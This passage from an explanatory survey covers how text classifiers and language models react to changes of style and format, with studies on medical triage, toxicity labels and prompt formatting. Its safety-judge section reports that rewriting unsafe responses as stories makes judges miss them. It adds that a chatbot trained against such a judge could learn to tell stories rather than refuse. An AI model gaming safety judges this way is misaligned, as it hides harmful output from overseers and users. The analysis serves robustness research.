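BERT and GPT-2 also differ in design and initial training, so the researchers ran a more controlled comparison on artificial data, using two small networks of nearly equal size. The generative one again relied more on the misleading feature. They attribute this to a generative model having to account for everything that varies with the label, including style. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, a hybrid that trains on the whole text but predicts only a label word at the end did better than both in several cases. The results are good evidence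 that generative classifiers are not automatically safe, but weaker evidence about how the language models rank, because the researchers trained those models with a single random seed.

### Underspecification

A random seed determines details of training such as a network's starting weights, and it usually has little effect on ordinary test scores. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same data to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on ordinary test sentences. But on pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

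D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Suppose the cues in the two-cue example had both been right for every training message. A model that used only content, a model that used only style, and any mixture of the two would all score 100 per cent. There would be no basis in the data for choosing between them, and which one the clinic gets could depend on the seed.

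This differs from the original example, where style was the better cue and every well-trained model would have relied on it. D'Amour and colleagues call that a structural failure. Retraining on the same data would reproduce it, but retraining an underspecified model might add or remove a dependence on style without changing the test score.

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the sentence-pair experiment with 100 more BERT models and added other tests, including one with spelling errors. Accuracy on ordinary sentences predicted the results poorly. Its rank correlation was about 0.4 with accuracy on misspelled text and near zero with accuracy on several other tests. Some failures on tests like these may come from unfamiliar grammar, though. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, tested a newer model, RoBERTa-large, on pairs that share most of their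 words but do not follow from each other. The model scored 56.2 per cent on a specially built set and 93.6 per cent on similar pairs from the original data.

The same problem appears in hospital records. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury, and all scored within about two points of each other on the main test. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Two models that differed only in their random seeds reacted very differently, and most of the decisions that changed in one model were for different patients or times than those that changed in the other. The records contained no free text, but the timing of a hospital's blood tests is partly an administrative habit, like the layout of a form.

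### Counterfactual invariance

One way to say that a model should ignore style is to require that its output stay the same when only the style changes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this into a definition. Let *Z* be the attribute that should not matter, and let X(z) be the document as it would have been if *Z* had been *z*, with everything else the same. A model *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if

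f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

except in cases that have probability zero. The word-count model that scored the plain chest message at 0.83 and the casual one at 0.13 violates this condition.

An invariant model can still be wrong, and so can one that is not brittle. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should alter the label.

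Veitch and colleagues showed that what invariance to style implies for ordinary data depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. In ordinary data, each document exists in only one version. A clinic, for example, never sees the message that the same patient would have written in another style.

- The label causes the text. A heart attack comes first and leads the patient to write. The scores of an invariant model are then independent of style among documents with the same label: f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. Among urgent messages, casual and formal ones should have the same distribution of scores, and the same should hold among routine messages.
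- The text causes the label. A physician reads the message and judges it urgent. If style and label are associated only because something else influences both, the scores should be independent of style overall: f(X) ⊥ Z. Casual and formal messages should then have the same distribution of scores, whatever their labels.

The association between style and urgency may instead come from selection, if the clinic kept only certain combinations of the two. In that case, if style adds nothing to the rest of the text, the first condition replaces the second, even though the text causes the label.

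A good model can fail if it is given the wrong test. Suppose 20 per cent of casual messages and 5 per cent of formal ones are urgent, and a classifier flags 90 per cent of urgent messages and 2.2 per cent of routine ones in both styles. It passes the first test because these rates are the same in both styles. It fails the second because, out of 1,000 messages in each style, it flags 198 casual ones and 66 formal ones. In one of Veitch and colleagues' experiments, training a model to satisfy the wrong condition made it more sensitive to changes in wording.

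It is often unclear whether the label influences the text or the text determines the label. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, points out that a writer may have the label in mind when writing, while an annotator has to read the text to choose it. For triage, the direction depends on how the clinic obtained its labels. In the Medicaid study, physicians assigned the labels by reading the messages. If the researchers had used later hospital admissions as labels instead, the illness would have come before the text.

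Passing the right test still does not prove invariance, because the scores of individual messages could change with style in ways that cancel out across the group. The theory also assumes that the part of the text unaffected by style is independent of style in the data. This is doubtful in a clinic, where younger patients may write more casually and also have different illnesses. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that when this assumption fails, their method discards more information than it needs to.

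### When style is evidence

Veitch and colleagues' definition of counterfactual invariance leaves the analyst to decide which attributes belong in *Z*, and researchers disagree about how to decide. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) reviewed 287 papers and found four reasons for calling a correlation spurious. The most common, given in 44 per cent of papers, was that the correlation would not hold in new data. The others were that it was irrelevant to the task (36 per cent), that it was harmful (28 per cent), and that a human would not use it (18 per cent). Some papers gave more than one reason.

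According to Eisenstein, Gardner and colleagues take the strict view that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, because context can reverse the meaning of any word. Eisenstein replies that such correlations are almost unavoidable and are not all of the same kind. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will predict a positive review. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Reviewers who dislike pizza are also easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism, so the correlation with "pizza" is less likely to hold in new data.

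Joshi and colleagues measure this difference with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label in a document that has both. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label in a document that has neither. A film director's name is low on both, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a model should use it together with the words around it.

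Capital letters and exclamation marks may help a spam filter predict spam, but a fraudulent request for bank details is still fraudulent when rewritten in polite prose, and adding exclamation marks to a birthday invitation does not make it spam. Style is neither necessary nor sufficient for a message to be spam, so on this account the filter should ignore it. Using style does catch spam today, but spammers can easily change how they write, and the filter may block honest people who write similarly.

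**A panicked triage message.** A patient writes "please please help, it won't stop!!!" Rewriting the message calmly would not make the patient any less ill, so the tone looks irrelevant by the same reasoning. But deleting the words "chest pain" would not cure the patient either. When the illness causes the text, no edit to the text changes the correct label, so this kind of test cannot separate evidence from decoration. (Cooling a thermometer doesn't cure a fever, but its reading is still evidence.)

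Whether tone is evidence depends on what caused it. Panic may come from the illness, which makes it evidence, or it may just be how the patient always writes. The two often look alike in a single message, though the patient's earlier messages might help distinguish them. The counterfactual for *Z* should therefore be the same illness in a patient with different writing habits. A model invariant to those habits could still respond to a change from a patient's usual tone.

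A nurse would probably notice panic in a message, and ignoring it could delay care for someone too frightened to describe the symptoms. But stoical patients and people writing in a second language may sound calm when they are seriously ill. Letting panic raise a message's priority but never lower it could still delay their care, because if nurses can answer only 100 messages a day, each message that moves up pushes another one down. It is also uncertain whether panic indicates more or less urgency, since the hospital staff in Illinois associated urgency with bluntness.

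When a classifier marks writing for clear sentences and an appropriate tone, changing the style changes the correct mark, so the classifier has to use style. The same features should not affect a mark for knowledge of chemistry, and neither mark should depend on the file type or the font.

Automated searches for shortcuts rely on the same judgement. *UNMASK* (2026) prompts a language model to propose surface patterns that are "not logically necessary for the classification task", then turns each into a rule that a computer can check. Exclamation marks would be a fair candidate in a spam filter but a disputed one in triage. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) similarly warns that benchmarks may build in ideas of what counts as spurious that suit only some settings.

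When style is real but unreliable evidence, whether to use it depends partly on how long its association with the label is likely to last. In the first two-cue example, using style raises accuracy by 10 percentage points while the association holds and lowers it by 35 if the association disappears. If all errors are equally serious, using style raises expected accuracy only when the chance of the association disappearing is below 10/45, or 22 per cent. With the second content cue, using style raises accuracy by 11.5 points while the association holds and does not change it if the association disappears, because style decides only the cases where the content cues disagree. It would still lower accuracy by 11.5 points if the association reversed.

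## The same content in a different writing style

To study brittleness, researchers usually have a language model rewrite existing documents in another style. But a rewrite can change the meaning as well as the tone. For example, a nurse could reasonably treat "I might have some chest pain" differently from "I have chest pain". The reliability of these experiments therefore depends on how well the researchers checked that the correct label stayed the same.

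### Typos, stray spaces and tone in patients' messages

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, asked four language models three yes-or-no questions about each patient: should the patient manage the problem at home, should they come in to be seen, and do they need a resource such as a lab test or a referral? The models were GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a smaller model built for medicine. The main test used 61 cancer cases, each with a summary and a question from the patient, and 147 health questions posted on Reddit.

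Gourabathina and colleagues changed each text in nine ways. They used simple rules to insert typos, extra whitespace or exclamation marks, or to put everything in lower or upper case. They used Llama-3-8B to swap or remove the patient's gender, add hedging ("uncertain" language), or make the message more expressive ("colourful" language). They chose the changes to imitate particular groups of patients. Hedging, for example, was meant to imitate people with health anxiety, and typos and extra whitespace people with limited English or little experience of computers.

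To keep the correct answer fixed, the researchers removed cases in which gender mattered medically, kept the edits small, and left medication lists and earlier diagnoses alone. They also reported how each edit affected the length and sentiment of the texts. Colourful language made the cancer texts 15 per cent longer on average. The sentiment scores are less useful as a check because the sentiment tool evidently depends on capital letters. Putting the cancer texts in lower case changed no words but moved their average score from −0.74 to −0.94, a larger change than colourful language caused.

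Extra spaces are very unlikely to change what a patient has reported, but a language model's rewrite might. The whitespace results are therefore more reliable than the tone results, although tone had larger effects. The table shows the results for the question about managing at home, as percentage-point differences from the original messages, averaged over the four models and both collections.

| Change to the message | Answer changed | Less care recommended |
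|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Extra whitespace | 6.4 | 3.6 |

Many of the reductions in care were mistakes. Colourful language raised the rate of wrongly reduced care on this question by 5.9 points, and uncertain language by 2.3. Answers about whether the patient should come in changed less often, by 5.4 points for colourful language and 0.9 for extra whitespace. Extra whitespace also led to about 7 per cent more errors for women than for men.

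MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the main result as a 7 to 9 per cent increase in suggestions to self-manage. That range appears to be how often answers changed, including changes towards more care. The increase in suggestions to stay at home was smaller, and the increase for typos may have been due to chance.

### Medical students as a comparison

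People may also change their decisions when the wording changes. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked 36 medical students and four language models the same three questions about 800 texts, which included original, uncertain and colourful versions of 100 messages. Three students read each text, and no student saw two versions of the same case. The researchers did not assume the students' answers were correct, so the study measures how stable the decisions were, not how accurate.

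Its measure of stability is mutual information. Let *a* be the answer to the original text and *b* the answer to the altered one, each either 0 or 1. Then

MI = Σ P(a,b) · ln [ P(a,b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

where the sum covers the four combinations of answers. It is zero when the first answer is no help in predicting the second, and it rises as the two become more closely linked. The students scored higher than the models on nearly every question and type of change, and the researchers conclude that gender and style affect the models more than people.

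Mutual information is a doubtful basis for that conclusion, because its maximum depends on how evenly the answers are split. A model that recommended home care for 2 per cent of patients and never changed its answer would have a mutual information of 0.10. Students who recommended home care for 40 per cent of patients and changed their answer for one patient in ten, equally often in each direction, would have a mutual information of 0.35, and so would appear more stable than the model. The real models were close to this extreme, since they almost never recommended home care and almost always recommended a test or referral. The researchers used mutual information because average recommendation rates conceal changes in individual cases, but when those rates are extreme, mutual information also makes it hard to compare the models with people.

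Different students read the two versions of each case, so ordinary disagreement between readers also made the students look less stable. They disagreed often, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.2 and 0.4.

In another part of the study, the researchers changed the form of the text, and the students' recommendations shifted more than the models'. GPT-4 turned medical case descriptions into conversations between a doctor and a patient, then summarised what the patient had said. With the summaries, the students recommended home care over 30 per cent more often and resources 20 per cent less often, while the models' average recommendations stayed about the same. The researchers suggest that the summaries may have left out or obscured relevant details. If so, the content had changed, and the students may have been right to respond to the change.

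### Physicians and five models

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison. They recruited ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience and measured accuracy on the same three questions. Three physicians read each version of a case, and none saw more than one version of the same case. The majority vote on the original version served as the correct answer. The physicians agreed with one another much more than the students had, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84 on the original cases.

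GPT-4o rewrote the messages under stricter instructions than in the earlier studies. It could add at most one or two intensifiers or hedges to a sentence, and it had to keep the patient's main question. In one example, a patient wrote that their arms "sometimes hurt" after a sneeze, and GPT-4o changed this to "really sometimes hurt".

On the original cases, GPT-4o's accuracy averaged 91.7 per cent over the three questions, slightly above the physicians' 90.5. Its performance fell sharply when the tone changed. The largest fall was on whether the patient should come in, where colourful language lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.953 to 0.736. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on cases where the correct answer is yes and its accuracy on cases where the correct answer is no. Llama 3.3 70B's balanced accuracy hardly changed on average over the three questions and both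 tones.

These figures compare different sets of cases. The researchers changed the tone of only the cancer messages and forum posts, but the original score of 0.953 also covers exam-style cases and other vignettes written by professionals. The paper also gives plain accuracy for each collection, which allows a fairer comparison. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.5 to 78.5 per cent on the forum posts and from 94.8 to 86.2 per cent on the cancer messages. Across these two collections combined, it fell by about 14 percentage points, compared with 16 when the original score includes every collection. The different mix of cases therefore explains only a small part of the fall.

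Llama is also less stable than it appears. Its balanced accuracy on the same question started at only 0.686, and the researchers attribute its steadiness to this low starting point. On the forum posts, its plain accuracy fell from 85.5 to 81.8 per cent.

To check that the correct answer had not changed, the researchers repeated the analysis with only the cases in which the physicians' majority vote matched for both versions. This left 197 of 223 cases for colourful language and 202 for uncertain language on the question of coming in. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

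| Reader | Original | Colourful | Original | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 93.9 | 94.8 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 86.8 | 96.0 | 86.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.8 | 85.5 | 87.6 | 83.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | 72.4 | 73.0 | 72.1 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93.4 | 77.7 | 93.0 | 73.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 82.6 | 61.2 | 83.0 | 61.2 |

GPT-4o still lost 8 to 9 points, so most of its errors did not come from cases where the rewriting had changed the physicians' verdict. The researchers selected the cases in which the physicians' majority had not changed, so the physicians' stability in this table is not a finding. As the researchers point out, an unchanged yes or no does not prove that two versions are medically equivalent. A rewrite could make a case look less urgent without changing the majority vote.

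MedGemma was the most stable model but inaccurate. Always giving the more common answer would have scored about 84 to 86 per cent across the benchmark.

GPT-4o was sometimes steadier than the physicians. When the forum posts became more colourful, the physicians' accuracy on home care fell by 4.6 points and GPT-4o's by 2.6. On the cancer messages, the physicians' accuracy fell by 8.1 points and GPT-4o's by 10.3. These figures probably exaggerate the physicians' losses, because each physician's vote on the original version helped set the correct answer, while their vote on the altered version did not. Even so, the evidence that models are more sensitive than physicians is much stronger for deciding who should come in than for deciding who can stay at home.

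### Was it the tone or the rewriting?

The benchmark also contains versions in which GPT-4o swapped or removed the patient's gender. Comparing these with the changes of tone helps show what caused the losses. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost on whether the patient should come in, again using only cases where the physicians' majority answer did not change.

| Model | Gender swapped | Gender removed | Colourful | Uncertain |
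|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.0 | 3.4 | 8.1 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 13.8 | 15.9 | 15.7 | 19.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 23.1 | 23.7 | 21.4 | 21.8 |

GPT-4o lost more than twice as much accuracy when the tone changed as when the gender did, which suggests that tone itself mattered. DeepSeek lost almost the same amount for all four changes. Hedging, intensifiers and a switch from "he" to "she" are unlikely to do equal damage, so these losses more likely came from something the four versions had in common, such as having passed through GPT-4o, or from some difference between the runs on original and altered texts. The gender versions cover more collections than the tone versions, so the comparison is not exact.

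A useful control would have GPT-4o copy or lightly paraphrase each message without changing its tone or the patient's gender. If DeepSeek lost 20 points on those versions too, neither tone nor gender would be the main cause. The 2025 study partly avoids this problem because it inserted its typos and spaces with simple rules instead of a language model.

### More care or less?

In the 2025 study, models tended to recommend less care when messages were altered. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, models already recommended more care than the physicians thought necessary, and they often recommended even more when messages were altered. Both studies drew on the same two collections of patient messages, but they used different models to rewrite the texts and mostly different models to answer the questions. It is unclear which difference reversed the result.

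Even within the 2026 benchmark, rewording a patient's message led models to recommend more care in some cases and less in others. One patient had stomach pain after a spicy lunch. The physicians saw no need for a test or referral in either version. None of the five models recommended one for the original message, but all five did when the message was more hesitant. Another patient had found swallowing difficult and painful for a week. The rewrite added "some" before "difficulty swallowing" and asked whether this was "likely" a side effect of treatment. The physicians still wanted to see the patient and order a test or referral, but four of the five models stopped recommending either.

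A clinic could not correct both kinds of error by making a model more cautious. That might restore the second patient's appointment, but it would also send more people like the first patient for unnecessary tests. None of the five models is a current frontier model, so these errors may differ in size in newer systems.

### Safety judges

Safety judges, which are language models that decide whether another model's response is harmful, have a similar weakness. Developers use them to measure how often a chatbot produces dangerous material and to block that material before it reaches users. Since judges classify the chatbot's responses, the relevant style here is the chatbot's.

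In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four judges on 100 responses, half of them unsafe. A language model rewrote each response as a bulleted list, a formal news report and a story, with instructions to keep the meaning and the same keywords. A person who could not see the original labels then labelled the rewritten responses. The new labels matched the old ones for all of the lists and stories and for 99 per cent of the news reports. Relabelling is a more direct check than measuring length or sentiment, because it tests the label that the judge has to predict.

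The table gives each judge's false negative rate, the share of unsafe responses that it called safe.

| Judge | Original | List | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

HarmBench's judge missed three times as many unsafe responses when they were rewritten as stories. Rewriting responses as lists raised every judge's overall accuracy by one or two percentage points. LLaMA Guard's results barely changed, although rewriting responses as stories increased its false alarms from 6 to 9 of the 50 safe responses.

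There are only 50 unsafe responses, so each one accounts for 0.02 of the rate. HarmBench's increase is 12 responses, which is unlikely to be chance if few responses changed in the other direction. WildGuard's increase is only 5 responses, and even if none changed in the other direction, five random changes would all go the same way about one time in 16. The small gains from lists are only one or two responses and could easily be noise.

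Stories also reduced false alarms for the three judges that missed more unsafe responses. HarmBench's false positive rate fell from 0.22 to 0.14, ShieldGemma's from 0.10 to 0.04 and WildGuard's from 0.12 to 0.06. These judges therefore became more likely to call a response safe, whether or not it was. If they worked by comparing a score with a threshold, stories would have lowered the scores of both safe and unsafe responses. The drop in false alarms partly offset the extra misses in overall accuracy, so HarmBench's accuracy fell only from 0.83 to 0.75 even though its misses tripled.

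This can distort a comparison between chatbots. Suppose two chatbots each give 50 unsafe responses in 100, but the first writes in lists and the second in stories. At the rates that Eiras and colleagues measured, HarmBench's judge would flag 51 responses from the first and 39 from the second, so the second would wrongly appear safer. A developer who trained a chatbot to score well with this judge might teach it to tell stories rather than to refuse.

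The human labels do not completely rule out a change of content, because they record only whether a response is harmful, not how harmful it is. Instructions within a dramatic story may be harder to follow than a numbered list. A judge that treats the story as less harmful could be partly right about the degree of harm and still give the wrong label.

### Dialect and toxicity

A language model produced the rewrites in these experiments, but in real text, style often differs between groups of people. African American English, for example, is a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on widely used collections of labelled tweets. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in this dialect or came from someone who identified as African American.

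That comparison used different tweets by different people, so it did not hold content fixed. The tweets may also have differed in topic or in how often they contained swear words. The researchers' other experiment kept the tweets the same and changed what annotators were told about them. Annotators who were told that a tweet was probably in African American English were significantly less likely to call it offensive. At least part of the problem was therefore in the labels before any classifier was trained on them.

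An ordinary test cannot detect such an error. Suppose annotators look at 1,000 harmless tweets in the dialect and wrongly label 200 of them offensive, and a classifier learns to reproduce their decisions exactly. Tested against those labels, it is 100 per cent accurate, but it flags a fifth of the harmless tweets. If its developers corrected it to flag none of them, its measured accuracy would fall to 80 per cent, and they would need new labels to see the improvement.

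A prompted language model does not learn from these labels, but it may have picked up a similar bias in its general training. *The Medium is the Message* cites research in which language models associated African American English with racial stereotypes. Such models could therefore plausibly treat posts in the dialect differently, but the finding does not show how often they would wrongly flag a harmless post.

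### Differences between tasks

Triage, safety judging and toxicity detection differ in their texts and in what counts as an error, so a model's robustness on one is weak evidence about the others. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova and colleagues found that an edit that often changed the answers in one task could have very little effect in another.

They also found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were less robust than ordinary models on some tasks. The triage benchmark is consistent with this. DeepSeek-R1, the only one of its five models that wrote out its reasoning first, lost the most accuracy on average across all the changes. But this is only one model, and its losses were similar in size across the changes, which suggests that much of the lost accuracy may have come from the rewriting process. The benchmark therefore cannot establish whether reasoning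 made the model more sensitive to style.

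## The same words in a different format

A change of format keeps every word, so it usually avoids the main doubt about experiments that rewrite texts in another style, which is whether the rewriting changed the meaning. If a clinic's software replaces a colon with a dash, the patient has still reported the same symptoms. But layout can carry content. "Chest pain" refers to the patient under the heading "Symptoms today" and to a relative under "Family history", so losing the heading changes what the document says.

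### What a new format does to the input

The table shows one short record in two formats. The token splits are invented, but they follow the patterns described earlier for leading spaces and capital letters. A dot marks a space that belongs to a token, and an arrow marks a new line.

| Record | Tokens | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom: chest pain; Onset: today | [Symptom] [:] [·chest] [·pain] [;] [·Onset] [:] [·today] | 8 |
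| SYMPTOM:chest pain (new line) ONSET:today | [SY] [MPT] [OM] [:] [chest] [·pain] [↵] [ON] [SET] [:] [today] | 11 |

The two versions share only "·pain" and the two colons. The model looks up different vectors for everything else, including "chest" and "today". A large model has probably seen both forms of a common word often enough in training to treat them alike, but a small model, or one fine-tuned on records in a single layout, may not have.

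A prompted model has no separate list of fields, so it also depends on separators and letter case to distinguish a label from the text that follows it. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) give an extreme example in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. Removing the colons after the labels "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4 to 83 per cent on a task with four possible answers. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so with the colons the model was probably giving almost every passage the same uncommon answer. Changing the case of the labels had smaller effects. Lower case raised accuracy from 61 to 71 per cent on one task, and capitals raised it from 37 to 44 per cent on another.

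The order of sections affects any model that takes account of word order. In most large language models, the vector for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the model can process a list of medicines in light of the patient's complaint only if the complaint comes first. Most evidence on order concerns worked examples in a prompt. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which rearranging the examples caused large swings in accuracy, and the best order for one model often did not suit another. It also cites a study in which the effect was much smaller when the prompt contained hundreds of examples.

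Order matters even more when a system has a length limit, because any text past the limit is lost. Format also affects how much text fits. The 256-token limit that Shifa and colleagues used has room for 32 copies of the record above in the first format but only 23 in the second.

Text extraction can do more damage than any of these changes. Suppose a scanned form contains this table:

| Symptom | Now | Last year |
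|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | yes | no |
| Fever | no | yes |

Software that reads row by row returns "Chest pain yes no Fever no yes". Software that reads column by column returns "Chest pain Fever yes no no yes", which puts the current "yes" for chest pain right after "Fever". A word-count model gives both versions the same score because the counts are the same, but it can't tell which symptom each "yes" belongs to in either version. An encoder or a large language model can use the original layout, so it can lose more accuracy when that layout is scrambled. The experiments below all start from clean digital text, so their results don't include losses from extraction.

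### FormatSpread

Sclar and colleagues developed FormatSpread to measure how much a prompted model's accuracy depends on format. It uses a grammar, a set of rules that generates formats a person might plausibly choose. Each field has a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar can change the separator, the letter case of the label, the spacing between fields, and the numbering of answer options, for example from "(A)" to "[A]" or "I". It keeps the labels' wording and the order of the fields, and excludes odd combinations, such as a line break after each label when the fields share a line.

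The result for each task is the spread:

spread = accuracy with the best format − accuracy with the worst format

Testing 320 formats on 1,000 documents would take 320,000 runs of the model. FormatSpread needs far fewer because it uses a method called Thompson sampling to concentrate them on the formats most likely to be the best or the worst. For each format, the program draws a random number from a Beta distribution. If the model has classified *S* of *N* documents correctly in that format so far, the distribution is centred near *S/N*, and it narrows as *N* grows. The program tests the format with the highest draw on another small batch, updates the counts and repeats. Halfway through its allotted runs, it switches to the lowest draw to search for the worst format. In one comparison with 51,200 runs, FormatSpread came within 1 percentage point of the true spread, while dividing the runs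 equally among the formats came within 4.

Sclar and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 320 formats and 53 tasks, with a budget of 40,000 runs per task. The median spread was 6.4 percentage points. A quarter of the tasks had a spread of at least 14.8 points, and the largest was 56. For LLaMA-2-70B, an open model of the same period, the median was 17.1 and the largest 87.6. The researchers scored GPT-3.5 by whether its output began with the expected answer, and LLaMA by which of the valid answers it gave the highest probability. The first method generally produced larger spreads, so the real difference between the models may be greater than it appears here.

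A spread is the accuracy gap between the best and worst of hundreds of formats, so it overstates the effect of a typical change. When the researchers changed a single element, such as one separator, accuracy moved by at least 5 points in 24 per cent of cases under the first scoring method and 11 per cent under the second. When they made two such changes in a row, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, as it would if the three accuracies were in random order. A developer therefore can't count on finding a good format by making small improvements one at a time.

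A format that worked well for one model often did not work well for another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points in one format, changing the format put the other model ahead by at least 2 points about 14 per cent of the time.

These experiments varied the developer's prompt template, which in use stays the same from one document to the next. As Sclar and colleagues acknowledge, a developer can reasonably choose one format that works and keep it. The spread then indicates the risk of editing the prompt later or moving it to a new model. It doesn't measure what happens when the incoming documents change.

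### Newer models

Later studies have found the same problem in newer models, though its size varies greatly. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarises a 2024 study that compared prompts written in plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. No format was best overall, and GPT-4, the more capable model, was less sensitive to format but still affected by it.

Su and colleagues changed only the character between the worked examples in a prompt, trying 30 possibilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many school and university subjects, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst characters was 16 points for Llama 3.1 70B, 18 for Llama 3.1 8B, 23 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o had the largest gap, from 79 per cent with "@" to 33 with a question mark, but it averaged 69 over all 30 characters, so the question mark was an extreme case. The gaps for the four open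 models were smaller on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, at between 2 and 10 points.

Su and colleagues also tested classification, using bank customers' queries from Banking77. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy ranged from about 20 to 80 per cent depending on whether a space or a new line separated the examples. The researchers had replaced the category names with codes such as "class_00", so the model could learn what each category meant only from the examples. The boundaries between examples therefore probably matter more here than in a prompt that asks whether a message is urgent.

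In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models and changed the questions themselves. The table shows the average accuracy that some of the models lost, in percentage points, across six multiple-choice tests. For each kind of change, the figures use the version that lowered accuracy most on each test, so they partly reflect chance. "Padding" means adding spaces, new lines or quotation marks before and after the text.

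| Model | Typos, spacing and dropped words | Padding | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that frontier models are about as sensitive as smaller open ones. Their results in the first column support this, but that column mixes format with spelling and missing words. Padding is the only change purely in format, and it lowered the two commercial models' scores by less than 2 points and the two 8-billion-parameter models' scores by 16 to 22. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made it look less robust than it can be. However, having Opus 4.5 write out its reasoning first made little difference, reducing its average loss from the most harmful typos, spacing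 and dropped words only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Both commercial models now have successors, which may behave differently.

### Is the model unstable, or the scoring?

Some of this sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. If the expected answer is "yes" and a new prompt leads the model to write "The answer is yes", a program that checks only the first word marks it wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring problems like this.

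The researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, then compared the usual automatic scoring with an LLM judge that decided whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. With the usual scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, but 12 results with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5. A range of 1.7 would fit the reported standard deviation.) Human annotators largely agreed with the judge. The judge made little difference on a set of mathematics problems, where the automatic scoring already recognised equivalent answers.

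Mehta (2026) found the same effect in *Format Sensitivity Index*. He put questions to four models with five sets of formatting instructions, and limited each answer to 24 tokens. The average gap between the best and worst instructions was 2 percentage points for Qwen2.5 72B and 76 for Phi-4. When he asked for a JSON object without Markdown, Phi-4 put Markdown code marks in front of it 85 per cent of the time. The scoring program could read only 3 per cent of these answers, and Phi-4's accuracy was below 1 per cent. Removing the marks before scoring would probably have recovered many of the answers.

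Hua and colleagues' argument fits Mehta's results well. It probably also explains part of GPT-3.5's spread of up to 56 points, because Sclar and colleagues scored that model by the start of its output. But Hua and colleagues used templates that GPT-4o had reworded, so they did not test whether the effects of changing colons and spaces, as FormatSpread does, would disappear when a judge scores the answers.

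The argument is weaker for classifiers that use the model's probabilities directly. For multiple-choice questions, the scoring that Hua and colleagues criticise picks the option with the highest probability, so it always gives a readable answer. They treat the instability of this scoring as an artefact because the model often writes the right answer when allowed to respond freely. That is fair in a test of what the model knows, but the triage method of Gatto and colleagues uses the probability of "YES" as its score and never produces a written answer for a judge to interpret. If a new format changes that probability, it changes the order in which the clinic sees its messages.

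An unreadable answer can still be a real failure in use. If a clinic's software treats any answer it can't read as "not urgent", a patient whose message the model classified correctly will still wait. Hua and colleagues also kept the questions unchanged, so their results can't explain the effect of extra whitespace in patients' messages.

### Answers that change while accuracy does not

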